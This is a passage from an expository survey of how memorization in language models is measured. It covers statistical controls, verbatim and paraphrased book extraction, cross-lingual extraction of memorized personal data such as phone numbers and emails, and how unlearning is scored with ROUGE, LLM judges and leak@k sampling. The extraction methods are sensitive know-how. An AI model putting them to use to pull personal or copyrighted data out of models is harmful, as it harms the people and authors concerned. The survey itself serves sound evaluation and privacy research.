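The guarantee depends on exchangeability. If the candidate is a non-member and the tester chose it in the same way as the controls, its score comes from the same source as theirs and is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top ten is therefore 10 in 1,000, leaving aside ties, which only make the test stricter. This argument holds however the scores are distributed, as long as the tester fixes the whole procedure in advance.

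The number of controls limits how low the false positive rate can be set. With 999 controls, the minimum is 0.1%, which requires a candidate to beat every control. The 1% false positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. If the controls are independent draws and ties don't affect the threshold, 95% of sets of 999 will have a true rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.7%.

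The rate applies to each candidate separately, so a tester who checks 2,000 passages that were never in the training data should expect about 20 false claims. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error among the candidates. To keep the chance of any false claim at 5%, a tester with 999 controls could then check no more than 50 passages. For longer lists, other methods limit the expected share of false claims among all claims.

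### Results for Wikipedia

The Wikipedia comparison by Cooper and colleagues applies this test to 5,000 candidate passages from OLMo 2's training data, with 5,000 passages from later entries as controls. Greedy decoding gives a yes-or-no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. The controls are used instead to set a floor, the rate at which the test would flag text that the model can't have memorized. For 10-token suffixes, the certified floor is 1.84% and the rate for training passages is 7.54%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions should be treated as false positives. The calculation does not identify which matches are false positives or show that any particular passage was unmemorized.

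The much lower floor for 50-token suffixes comes from a single reproduced control. That control contained text from before the cutoff, so it was really a member, and even this low floor is too high.

Probabilities allow a finer comparison. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix must have a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because many unseen 10-token suffixes are also very predictable. For a 50-token suffix, 0.0000089 is enough. After subtracting the false positive rate, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorization for 2.64% of members with the long suffix and 1.06% with the short one, although the raw greedy rate was higher for the short suffix.

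### Very small thresholds for books

Cooper and colleagues measure how much of a particular book a model has memorized by comparing that book with a later one by the same author. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data. For every overlapping 50-token stretch, they calculated the probability that the model would produce it after the preceding 50 tokens. They took the highest probability for original prose in the later book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used the result as the threshold for memorization in the earlier book.

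| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Share of the book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | one 50-token stretch | not reported |

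These thresholds are low because each is the product of 50 token probabilities. A passage reaches 10⁻²¹ if its tokens have an average (geometric mean) probability of about 0.38. That is high for new prose, which can usually continue in many plausible ways. An average of 0.1 would give 10⁻⁵⁰. A passage at 10⁻¹⁶ is therefore far more probable than text the model had not seen, even though a user has almost no chance of getting it by sampling.

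If a model reproduces a passage with probability 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of getting at least one copy. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore use the term "extractable memorization" only for text that clears the threshold and that someone could obtain within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable as exact copies and 18.7% as copies within five edits. In a dispute, the 68.5% figure is relevant to what the model has stored, while these lower figures are relevant to what a determined user could get out of it.

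The book thresholds have no certified false positive rate. Neighboring stretches share most of their words, so they aren't independent samples. Each threshold also depends on the single most predictable passage in one control book, and a different control book could have produced a different threshold. This is less of a concern because most of the coverage remains at a threshold 100,000 times higher, as the last column of the table shows.

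### What a failed test means

A company could not use a failed test to show that it had not trained on someone's book. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, yet almost none of it cleared the threshold. In the larger Wikipedia test, about 97% of the 50-token candidates failed at the 0.1% level, although all of them were in the training data. The method limits how often testers wrongly claim memorization, but not how often they miss it. When a passage fails, the model may never have memorized it, or may have stored it in a form that this prompt and score don't bring out.

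### Finding fair controls

If some controls were in the training data, they tend to score high and raise the threshold, so the tester misses real cases of memorization. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing them raised the measured memorization rate at the strictest level from 0.44% to 3.06%. The control books published after the training cutoff had the same problem. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in the model's training data, and a single quotation like that could have pushed the threshold close to 1. A publication date after the training cutoff therefore doesn't prove that a text contains nothing from the training data.

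Controls that are harder to predict than the candidates score too low, which lowers the threshold and leads the tester to make more false claims than α allows. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The study used 12 famous lines as members and measured how well the model's average loss (a low loss means a high probability) separated them from non-members, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.83 when the non-members were copies of famous lines with a word changed, and 0.94 when they were newly composed sentences in a different style. The samples are tiny, but both comparisons used the same model and the same 12 lines, so the difference didn't come from a change in what the model had memorized.

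The altered copies weren't fair controls either. In over 90% of pairs drawn from six novels, the model gave the original sentence a higher probability than a version with one word replaced by a near-synonym. The originals' tokens were about 1.5 times as probable on average. This gap was about the same for sentences that occurred once in the training data and those that occurred a hundred times, whereas a gap caused by memorization should grow with the number of copies. Nik Khah concludes that, at these counts, the gap came from the author's choice of word rather than from memorization.

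Sometimes no closely matched control text exists. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester has to use other mysteries, or English prose in general. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons if the tester describes the controls and limits the claim accordingly.

### Could the comparison work for meaning?

The p-value formula does not require a string score. A tester could ask a model about the content of candidate and control documents, have an LLM judge rate each answer from 0 to 10, and use the 10th-highest of 999 control ratings as the threshold. If the judge overrates both groups equally, the threshold rises with the candidates' ratings. Ties would be a problem, though. If 30 controls received a 10, no candidate could have a p-value below 0.031, so none would pass at the 1% level. A continuous score such as embedding similarity would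 avoid these ties.

Deciding what counts as a non-member is much harder. If two texts match whenever they have the same content, a non-member must have content that appears nowhere in the training data, in any wording or language. A paraphrase of a training document would then be a member and could not serve as a control. There may be no non-members among articles on well-known subjects. Checking would require searching the whole corpus by meaning, which takes too much computation for most testers.

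News from after the training cutoff is a poor match for older news, because a model can learn about an old event from many articles, even if it never saw the candidate article, but has no source for the new event. A high score would therefore show that the model learned the content somewhere in training, but not that it learned it from the candidate article. That may be enough if the content is a patient's diagnosis, but not if the aim is to show that a developer trained on a particular newspaper. Cooper and colleagues mention the related difficulty of designing a measure of meaning that detects memorization without also detecting generalization, which is one reason memorization research keeps to simple string distances with low tolerances.

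Invented content would avoid most of these difficulties for testers who control the training. They could write 1,999 short biographies of fictional people, add 1,000 chosen at random to the training data, and keep the rest as controls. The random choice makes the two groups exchangeable, and no other document contains the same facts as long as the biographies don't share details. Editing real records to create controls is riskier. For example, a changed diagnosis in a patient's file may fit the other symptoms less well, so a model that had never seen the file could still assign the original a higher probability.

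## Finding memorized content that is reworded or translated

An exact-match test can miss memorized content in both the training data and the output. A corpus may hold many slightly different versions of a text, so counting exact copies understates how often the model was trained on it. A model may also paraphrase a text, or reveal a detail from it when asked in another language.

### What altered copies teach a model

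Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy of a text adds to a model's memory of the original. They had Llama 2 7B write 200 passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. Each included passage appeared once verbatim and nine times in altered form, scattered through a public-domain book. They trained four small open models further on these books, then tested how well each model's token probabilities separated the original passages that were included from those left out.

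To put the results on a scale, they repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies of each passage. The exact duplicate equivalent, ρ, is the number of exact copies that one altered copy is worth. If nine altered copies strengthen the model's memory as much as 4.5 extra exact copies would, ρ is 0.5. These are some of the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Change to the 100-token passage | ρ |
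| --- | --- |
| One random token inserted between 20-token chunks | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.52 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
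| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

An altered copy of a text can contribute about 0.8 times as much to a model's memorization as an exact copy. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory because the model assembles the original from overlapping fragments.

They conclude that this memory is mainly syntactic, meaning it depends more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. With ten tokens replaced, choosing words that fit the context instead of random ones raised ρ by only 0.11. Replacing five more tokens lowered ρ by 0.13, even when the new words fit the context. A paraphrase that kept the meaning added no more than a copy with a fifth of its tokens scrambled. The paraphrases that worked best also kept the most of the original wording. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept about 73 of the original's 100 tokens on average, and Llama's kept only about 37.

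Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning. Their conclusion also depends on their measure, the probability of the original wording. That measure would hardly register a model that learned a fact from a paraphrase without coming to favor the original sentence. *Hubble* provides evidence that this kind of learning happens, because some of its models were trained on paraphrased biographies and could still supply the people's personal details.

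Widely repeated text often has many altered copies too. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Extrapolating from 5% of the corpus, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits, and more than 20,000 within 50. Some of these came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow the same template. The researchers don't expect a randomly chosen sequence to have many altered copies.

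### Does recall depend on meaning?

An older experiment seems to contradict the syntactic account. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia models with and without a set of new passages. As a model recited a memorized passage, they replaced its internal state at one token of the prompt with a state from unrelated text and checked whether the next memorized token changed.

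Huang and colleagues found that only some of the tokens depended on the prompt in this way, and that ordinary language prediction produced the rest. The states responsible for the prompt-dependent tokens were spread over several tokens and encoded high-level semantic features. In most of their comparisons, models also memorized natural passages better than the same passages with the tokens shuffled.

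Shilov and colleagues varied the training text and measured how well the model learned one particular wording, while Huang and colleagues included the exact wording in the training data and studied how the model retrieved it. Both findings can be true, because a model may use a passage's meaning to retrieve wording it has already learned, even if paraphrases would not have taught it that wording. The findings would conflict if Huang and colleagues had shown that paraphrases alone can teach a model the exact wording, but they did not test that.

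### Counting copied events and characters

A test for non-literal copying has to define what it means for two stories to have the same content. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, compare events and characters, since legal writers and courts have described the essence of a novel in those terms. The test has four steps:

1. GPT-4 picks about 20 important events from a study guide's summary of a novel. The summary also provides a list of the characters' names.
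2. The model being tested receives the beginning of a story, taken from one of the events, and a request to write an original story.
3. A smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, checks whether the new story mentions each event on the list. A program searches for the characters' names, ignoring any character the prompt has already named.
4. The story counts as copying if it exceeds a threshold of five events or three characters.

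Chen and colleagues ran 1,770 such prompts for 118 novels. To test literal copying separately, they gave the models 200 words of a book and counted a match if the continuation had a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 against the book's next 50 words.

| Model | Literal copying | Events | Characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with an n-gram filter | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
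| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Ippolito and colleagues' filter removed nearly all the literal copying but had almost no effect on the other two measures. A developer who checked only for matching strings would have concluded that the problem was solved. Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo copied less than GPT-3.5 Turbo by the literal measure but more by the other two.

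The percentages in different columns aren't comparable, because each test had its own prompts and threshold, and the literal test used 16 books that were probably in ChatGPT's training data. The results therefore don't show that Llama 3 8B copies characters 20 times as often as it copies text.

The event scorer also makes many mistakes. When Chen and colleagues compared it with human annotations, it had found 87% of the real events, but only 68% of the events it reported were correct. If a story barely passes the threshold with six reported events, probably only about four of them are real. Name matching was much more accurate, with 93% precision and 95% recall, so a verbatim rule works well here even though the test is for non-literal copying. A common first name can still match by accident, and so can a stock event, such as a hero leaving home. To interpret an event rate, a tester therefore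 needs to know how often the model's stories would match a novel it had never seen.

### Using a plot summary as the prompt

A later test reverses this approach by giving the model the content and searching its output for the original wording. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the fine-tuning study by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, each prompt contained a detailed plot summary of an excerpt from a novel and asked for a passage in the author's style. They reported that the outputs covered up to 85–90% of a book.

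Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measurement is invalid. Cooper is not a neutral party, having developed competing measures, but the objections are specific:

- The test counts any matching run of five words, far short of the usual 50 tokens.
- It makes 100 attempts for every excerpt and looks for matches anywhere in the book. A book with 300 excerpts produces 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book itself.
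- The summary is about half as long as the excerpt, follows its order, and often contains phrases from it.
- The study has no controls from outside the training data.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues deleted any five-word stretch that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't remove shorter phrases taken from it. Suppose the novel has "she left the green umbrella by the door" and the summary in the prompt has "left the green umbrella". If the model writes "left the green umbrella by", that is a five-word match with the novel, but four of the words were in the prompt.

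Cooper accepts the study's longest copies, some hundreds of consecutive words long, as genuine extraction. But the near-total coverage figures do not show that a model memorized most of a book. Running the same procedure on novels published after the model's training would show how much coverage the summaries produce alone.

### Asking in another language

Models can recognize books in translation. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, OWL (2025), that used book passages machine-translated into languages in which no translation had been published. GPT-4o named the title and author 69% of the time. It could not have memorized these translations, so it must have connected them with something it had learned in another language. But naming a book is much easier than reproducing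 its text, and a model could have learned enough about the plot from other sources to name it.

Nazare and colleagues tested for memorized personal data. They took the 200 tokens before a Twitter handle, email address or phone number in English web passages from the Pile, and had a model translate these prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. The output still had to match the original handle, address or number exactly. Exact matching is suitable here because these details are the same in every language.

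The table shows the number of details that two of the seven models reproduced, using Italian as the example.

| Model and type of detail | English prompt | Italian prompt | Italian as a share of English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, handles | 548 | 501 | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, emails | 329 | 192 | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, phone numbers | 388 | 103 | 27% |
| GPT-J 6B, handles | 1,020 | 450 | 44% |
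| GPT-J 6B, emails | 726 | 114 | 16% |
| GPT-J 6B, phone numbers | 495 | 16 | 3% |

The test used 9,005 prompts for handles, 4,695 for emails and 3,000 for phone numbers. In English, Llama reproduced only 6% of the handles, compared with 13% of the phone numbers, but translation reduced the leakage of handles much less.

One possible reason is that a translated passage still contains the names of people and companies, which may be enough for a model to guess a handle or an email address. The counts for these two types therefore probably include both memorized and guessed items. Phone numbers are much harder to guess unless they appear earlier in the passage, so the 103 that Llama produced from Italian prompts are better evidence of memorization.

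Nazare and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to training in several languages, which may give a model shared internal representations of the same content. GPT-J's training data was mostly English, while Llama 3.2 is multilingual. To check whether the models had seen the translations in training, the researchers searched the web for 200 translations per type of detail and found no matches. Llama may still have learned some of the contact details from other Italian pages, which can't be ruled out because its training data isn't public.

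Rewording the prompt reduced recall more than translating it did. With English paraphrases, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses as with the original English. Paraphrases in another language reduced this to about a tenth. In the multilingual models, close translations recovered many more than either kind of paraphrase. The translations kept the structure of each passage, while the paraphrases deliberately changed the sentence structure and the order in which people and things appeared. The models may have needed the original structure and order, as well as the general meaning, to recall the details.

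In a leak test, a paraphrased prompt that fails to elicit a detail is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized it. Close translations are worth testing alongside the English prompts, particularly if the model is multilingual.

### Tracing content to its source

When a model retells the plot of a novel, it may have learned it from the novel, from reviews and study guides, or from an encyclopedia, or it may have put together a plausible story from common conventions. The attribution problem is that a semantic match, unlike a long word-for-word copy, can't show which of these happened, however accurate the scorer is.

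Testers who control the training data can solve this problem by inserting items at random. *Hubble* pairs standard models, trained on ordinary web text, with perturbed models, trained on the same text plus book passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the items with zero copies serve as matched non-members.

Suppose a perturbed model names the right university for 70% of the people whose biographies were in its training data and for 15% of the people whose biographies were left out. The 15% comes from guessing or general knowledge, and the biographies account for the other 55 percentage points. This baseline is necessary because even *Hubble*'s standard models, which were not trained on any of the biographies, had learned associations between personal attributes. For example, a person's birthplace often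 indicates their nationality.

*Hubble* also separates memory for wording from memory for content. The researchers took pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording and put one of each pair, chosen at random, in the training data. A model that had learned only the content should prefer the sentence it saw about half the time. The models preferred it more often than that after as few as four copies. For longer passages, the number of copies needed to detect memorization depended on the score. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave detectably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages with four copies, but an exact-match test found no difference until there were 16 copies.

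Someone testing a commercial model can't insert text into its training data at random, but can partly make up for this by asking about rare details. *Hubble*'s invented biographies include a 32-character identifier that no one could guess, so a single correct answer is convincing evidence of memorization. For a novel, a tester could ask about small details that do not appear in summaries or reviews, such as the color of a minor character's coat.

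Suppose a model that had never seen the novel had a 10% chance of guessing each of ten such details. If the guesses were independent, it would get at least five right only about 0.16% of the time. Both assumptions need checking. A tester can estimate the guessing rate by asking similar questions about a later novel, and guesses about details from a single scene are unlikely to be independent. The model could also have learned a detail from a forum post that the tester didn't find.

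Authors can plant rare details in their own work before publishing it. Shilov and colleagues discuss "copyright traps", invented passages whose only purpose is to reveal later whether a model trained on the text. In earlier work, a 100-token trap had to be repeated about 1,000 times. Standard deduplication would remove exact repetitions, so Shilov and colleagues suggest varying the copies.

### Expression and ideas in copyright

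Copyright law is one reason to run both kinds of test. It generally doesn't protect facts or ideas, so a high score for knowledge of a book's content doesn't by itself indicate infringement. But it does protect more than the exact words. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, a 1930 case that US courts still follow, the court said that otherwise "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Chen and colleagues also cite later cases to show that using similar plots and characters can infringe copyright. A string test can miss this kind of copying, and a semantic test may count material that anyone is free to use.

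A plot can be described at many levels of detail. "An orphan goes to a new school" fits many novels, whereas a long series of specific incidents in the same order may fit only one. An event-based test is therefore more relevant to copyright if it reports which events matched and how specific they were. Even then, it does not settle the legal question, because fair use can permit some copying. Chen and colleagues say that no one should draw legal conclusions from their results. Cooper adds that neither memorization nor extraction shows whether people would use a model's output instead of buying the book, which courts also consider.

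Lawsuits are also about particular works. Cooper argued in a 2025 talk, *What Copyright Can Learn From Memorization Measurements of Language Models*, that an average extraction rate over a dataset does not fit such disputes well. Lemley, Cooper and colleagues (2026) have a paper with the same title. The experiments in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covered 200 books and 14 models, and the amount of memorization varied with both. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books in their entirety, so a low average across books could hide a complete copy of the book at issue.

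## Scoring answers after unlearning

The ideal result of unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model takes far too much computation, so unlearning methods try to approximate the result. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes what must be removed as the influence that comes only from the forget set.

A model retrained without the forget set still answers some questions about it correctly, by guessing or from other sources, and its wrong answers share many ordinary words with the right ones. Its score is therefore usually well above zero, and an unlearned model should score about the same. In small experiments, researchers can retrain a model this way and use it for comparison.

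### TOFU and MUSE

TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on the whole set and then try to make it forget some of the authors. In a common version called forget10, the model must forget 20 authors, or 400 questions. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have read about them anywhere else, and producing the retrained model takes only a second fine-tuning run on the other 180.

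MUSE, by Shi and colleagues, uses real text: BBC news articles and books. Two of its scores measure what a model f still holds. For VerbMem (verbatim memorization), the tester gives the model the first l tokens of a passage x and compares the continuation with the rest of the passage. For KnowMem (knowledge memorization), the tester asks a question q and compares the reply with a reference answer a. Each score is an average over a set D of passages or questions:

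VerbMem(f, D) = average over x in D of ROUGE-L( f(x[1…l]), x[l+1…] )

KnowMem(f, D) = average over (q, a) in D of ROUGE-L( f(q), a )

The names suggest one verbatim and one semantic criterion, but both scores count shared words. Only the prompts differ.

This is less of a problem for KnowMem than it sounds, because MUSE's reference answers are very short. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a question about the number that will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The reference answer is "669". The reply "It will be number 669" contains that word, so its recall is 1, but its F1 is only 0.33 because the four other words lower its precision. *Leak@k* uses recall for these questions, although recall ignores an added "not".

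After unlearning, a model's VerbMem score should be close to that of a model never trained on the forgotten text, even if that score is above zero. In *Revisiting the Past*, a model trained on all 29 of the benchmark's books scored 0.49 on the four it then had to forget, while a model retrained without those four scored 0.17. One unlearning method, GradDiff, lowered the score to 0.01, but the paper's own method came closer to the retrained model, with a score of 0.16.

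### Right answers and wrong answers with the same score

TOFU's reference answers are full sentences, and most of their words repeat the question or belong to a stock phrase. Only one or two words may state the fact the model has to forget. The table gives scores for four model answers that Reisizadeh and colleagues published. The scores count exact whole-word matches and treat a hyphenated name as one word.

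| Fact in the reference answer | Model's answer | Correct? | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction | Names fantasy instead, in the reference's phrasing | no | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Hsiao Yun-Hwa is part of the LGBTQ+ community | States this and adds a remark about diversity in literature | yes | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Ji-Yeon Park writes books on leadership | Names leadership, in different phrasing | yes | 0.48 | 0.46 |
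| Ji-Yeon Park writes books on leadership | Names architecture instead | no | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The wrong answer about Montenegro has the highest F1 of the four. The model had lost Montenegro's genre but kept the words around it, and those words account for the score. (Reisizadeh and colleagues report 0.8 for this answer, which is its recall if the reference also contains the words "the genre of". The printed reference lacks them.) The correct answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa loses precision because it continues for another eleven words. For Ji-Yeon Park, getting the subject right raises F1 by 0.03.

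The errors from scoring wrong answers too high and correct answers too low don't reliably cancel out, because their relative size depends on how each unlearning method changes the model's phrasing.

Embedding similarity does no better here. The wrong answer about Montenegro had a cosine similarity of 0.826 with its reference, and the correct answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa had 0.868. A threshold that separates them would have to fall in that narrow gap, and it might not work for other questions. An entailment model and an LLM judge each classified both answers correctly.

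### What the judges have to decide

Several papers from 2025 replace ROUGE with a judge, but they give it different tasks.

Reisizadeh and colleagues give GPT-4o mini the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask for a yes or no on whether the model's answer correctly conveys the essential information. They also use an entailment model to check whether the reference follows from the model's answer. Strictly speaking, it often doesn't follow. For example, the reference on Ji-Yeon Park mentions organizational effectiveness, and the model's answer about leadership doesn't, yet the entailment model accepted that answer. A tester would want this result in a leak test, but it shows that the entailment model applies a looser standard than logical entailment.

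In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) give Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask whether the two answers are equivalent. They report the percentage of correct answers instead of the average ROUGE score. Their standard for forgetting is stricter than most, since a model has to fail on every rewording of a question that they try.

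They also point out that many TOFU questions take a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an invented author has received international recognition. A model that has forgotten everything will get about half of these right, and no judge can fix that. Their own dataset asks open questions about minor historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, where the answer is a specific name, date or place.

In *Revisiting the Past*, GPT-4o receives the unlearned model's answer and a list of candidates: the true answer, the retrained model's answer and several false ones. It picks the candidate whose facts are closest to those in the unlearned model's answer, or none if that answer is gibberish or unrelated to all of them. On the forget set, the forgetting score is the share of questions for which GPT-4o does not pick the true answer, and the recovery score is the share for which it picks the retrained model's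 answer. The recovery score comes closer to the stated aim of unlearning. A model that produces only gibberish would have a perfect forgetting score but a recovery score of zero.

The judge's choices can be compared with the ROUGE-L scores for the same models. A person checked 200 of these choices and agreed with 96% of them. The results here are for OLMo 2 7B on forget10. *Revisiting the Past* proposes the MSA method, and NPO, UNDIAL and RMU are earlier methods.

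| Model | ROUGE-L with the true answer | Judge picks the true answer | Judge picks the retrained model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on all authors | 0.71 | 81% | 14% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.37 | 1% | 99% |
| MSA | 0.33 | 16% | 42% |
| NPO | 0.33 | 29% | 30% |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 52% | 23% |
| RMU | 0.14 | 8% | 8% |

The judge found UNDIAL's answers still closest to the truth for half of the questions, although its ROUGE-L score is within 0.02 of the retrained model's and suggests almost perfect unlearning. MSA and NPO have the same ROUGE-L score, but the judge picked the true answer nearly twice as often for NPO as for MSA. RMU has by far the lowest overlap because the model often refuses to answer. *Revisiting the Past* notes that such refusals could reveal which authors were in the forget set.

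### Why one answer per question is too few

Most unlearning tests take one greedy answer to each question. As with memorization tests, this says little about what a user who asks repeatedly will see. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a score called leak@k, which is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, S_k) ]

Each S is the score of one answer, from 0 to 1, under a base scorer the tester chooses. Reisizadeh and colleagues list five: ROUGE-L, embedding similarity, an entailment model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions and an LLM judge. The choice depends on the reference answers. They use entailment and a judge for TOFU's long sentences. They use ROUGE-L recall for MUSE's keywords, partly because, unlike a yes-or-no score, it can give partial credit.

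Taking the best of exactly k answers would give a noisy estimate, so they generate n = 200 answers per question and average the best score over every possible group of k. With a yes-or-no scorer, if c of the n answers leak, the estimate for that question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose 2 of the 200 answers leak. The estimate is 0.01 for a single answer, 0.15 for 16 answers and 0.87 for 128. A greedy test could easily have passed this question.

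The table gives the average over TOFU's forget set for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The model sampled its answers from its full distribution, and the entailment model scored them.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on all authors | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
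| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. For NPO, the chance of a leak rises from about one in five with one answer to three in four with 128. But the retrained model, which never trained on these authors, also "leaks" the answer to 62% of the questions when given 128 attempts. These leaks must be lucky guesses or errors by the scorer, and the yes-or-no questions alone would produce many of them. The part of NPO's score that could come from remembered material is therefore closer to the difference between the two models' scores, which is 0.04 for one answer and 0.12 for 128.

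By the same comparison, BLUR-NPO is slightly below the level of a model that never saw the data, and RULE is far below it. RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, samples answers during unlearning, uses a scorer to find those that leak, and adds them to the forget set. It therefore trains against much the same kind of test that the table reports. Whether 0.041 is better than 0.622 depends on the purpose. For a home address, nobody would want the model to give the right answer, even by chance. If the aim is to match the retrained model, RULE's score is too low.

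Taking the maximum also raises the false positive rate. If a scorer wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one in a group of 128 harmless answers about 72% of the time, so a scorer that is accurate enough for one answer per question may be useless at k = 128.

Averaging over samples, however, hides the leaks that greedy decoding misses. For NPO, 19.0% of greedy answers leaked, and sampled answers leaked 20.5% of the time on average. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that these figures are similar because two opposite shifts nearly cancel. Sampling raised the leak rate from 0% to 10.7% on questions that had passed the greedy test and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% on those that had failed.

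A single unlikely token can lead a model to produce an answer that unlearning was meant to remove. In one MUSE question, about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland (£45.50), the model gave the correct first digit after the pound sign an average probability of about 0.18. Once it had picked that digit, later ones became much more likely, and the final zero had an average probability of 0.86. These averages come from only two samples that leaked the answer, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

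The results also depend on the sampling settings. Many systems use top-p sampling, which picks each token from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with k, even at a high temperature. Testers should therefore use both the deployed system's settings and the loosest settings its users can choose.

On MUSE's news questions, NPO's score, this time measured by ROUGE-L recall, rose from 0.23 for one answer to 0.94 for 128. Guesses can count as leaks here too. Within 64 samples, the retrained model wrote that the new bus route would be 669. It had never trained on the article, but the number is not hard to guess for a route that replaces route 666.

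### Testing the metrics

The examples so far are single answers that a metric scores incorrectly. Dorna and colleagues wanted to know how often a metric is wrong about a whole model, so they built models for which they already knew the correct result.

The faithfulness test uses 30 models fine-tuned on data that included the facts in forget10 and 30 fine-tuned on data that did not. To make the groups harder to tell apart, some models in the first group learned the facts from paraphrased answers or from biographies, and some in the second were trained on false answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities. A metric's faithfulness is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen model from the first group higher than a randomly chosen model from the second. A faithfulness of 1 means the metric separates the groups perfectly, and 0.5 means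 it does no better than chance.

A metric should also keep its verdict when someone tampers with the model, and Dorna and colleagues call this robustness. They took about 400 models that had gone through unlearning and applied two interventions. Quantization stores the model's weights at lower precision. It can't add knowledge, so if a metric's score goes up afterwards, the metric had missed something. Relearning trains the model on the forget set again. A model that has really forgotten should relearn no faster than the retrained model learns the material for the first time. The two scores are

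Q = min( score before / score after, 1 )

R = min( gain of the retrained model / gain of the unlearned model, 1 )

If relearning raises the retrained model's score by 0.10 and the unlearned model's by 0.30, then R is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33. Robustness is the harmonic mean of the average Q and the average R, so a low value for either lowers it sharply. The test excludes models that lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and models that the metric itself does not classify as unlearned.

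Of the 12 metrics that Dorna and colleagues compared, the most reliable overall was Extraction Strength. It measures how much of the reference answer a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the answer has |y| tokens and the model needs the first k of them, then

ES = 1 − k / |y|

If the correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in Historical Fiction" and each word counts as one token, a model that produces the whole sentence unaided scores 1. A model that writes "fantasy" as the genre, and completes the sentence correctly only after the tester supplies the first six of the seven words, scores 1 − 6/7, or about 0.14. ROUGE-L gave a similar mistake a score of 0.63 or more.

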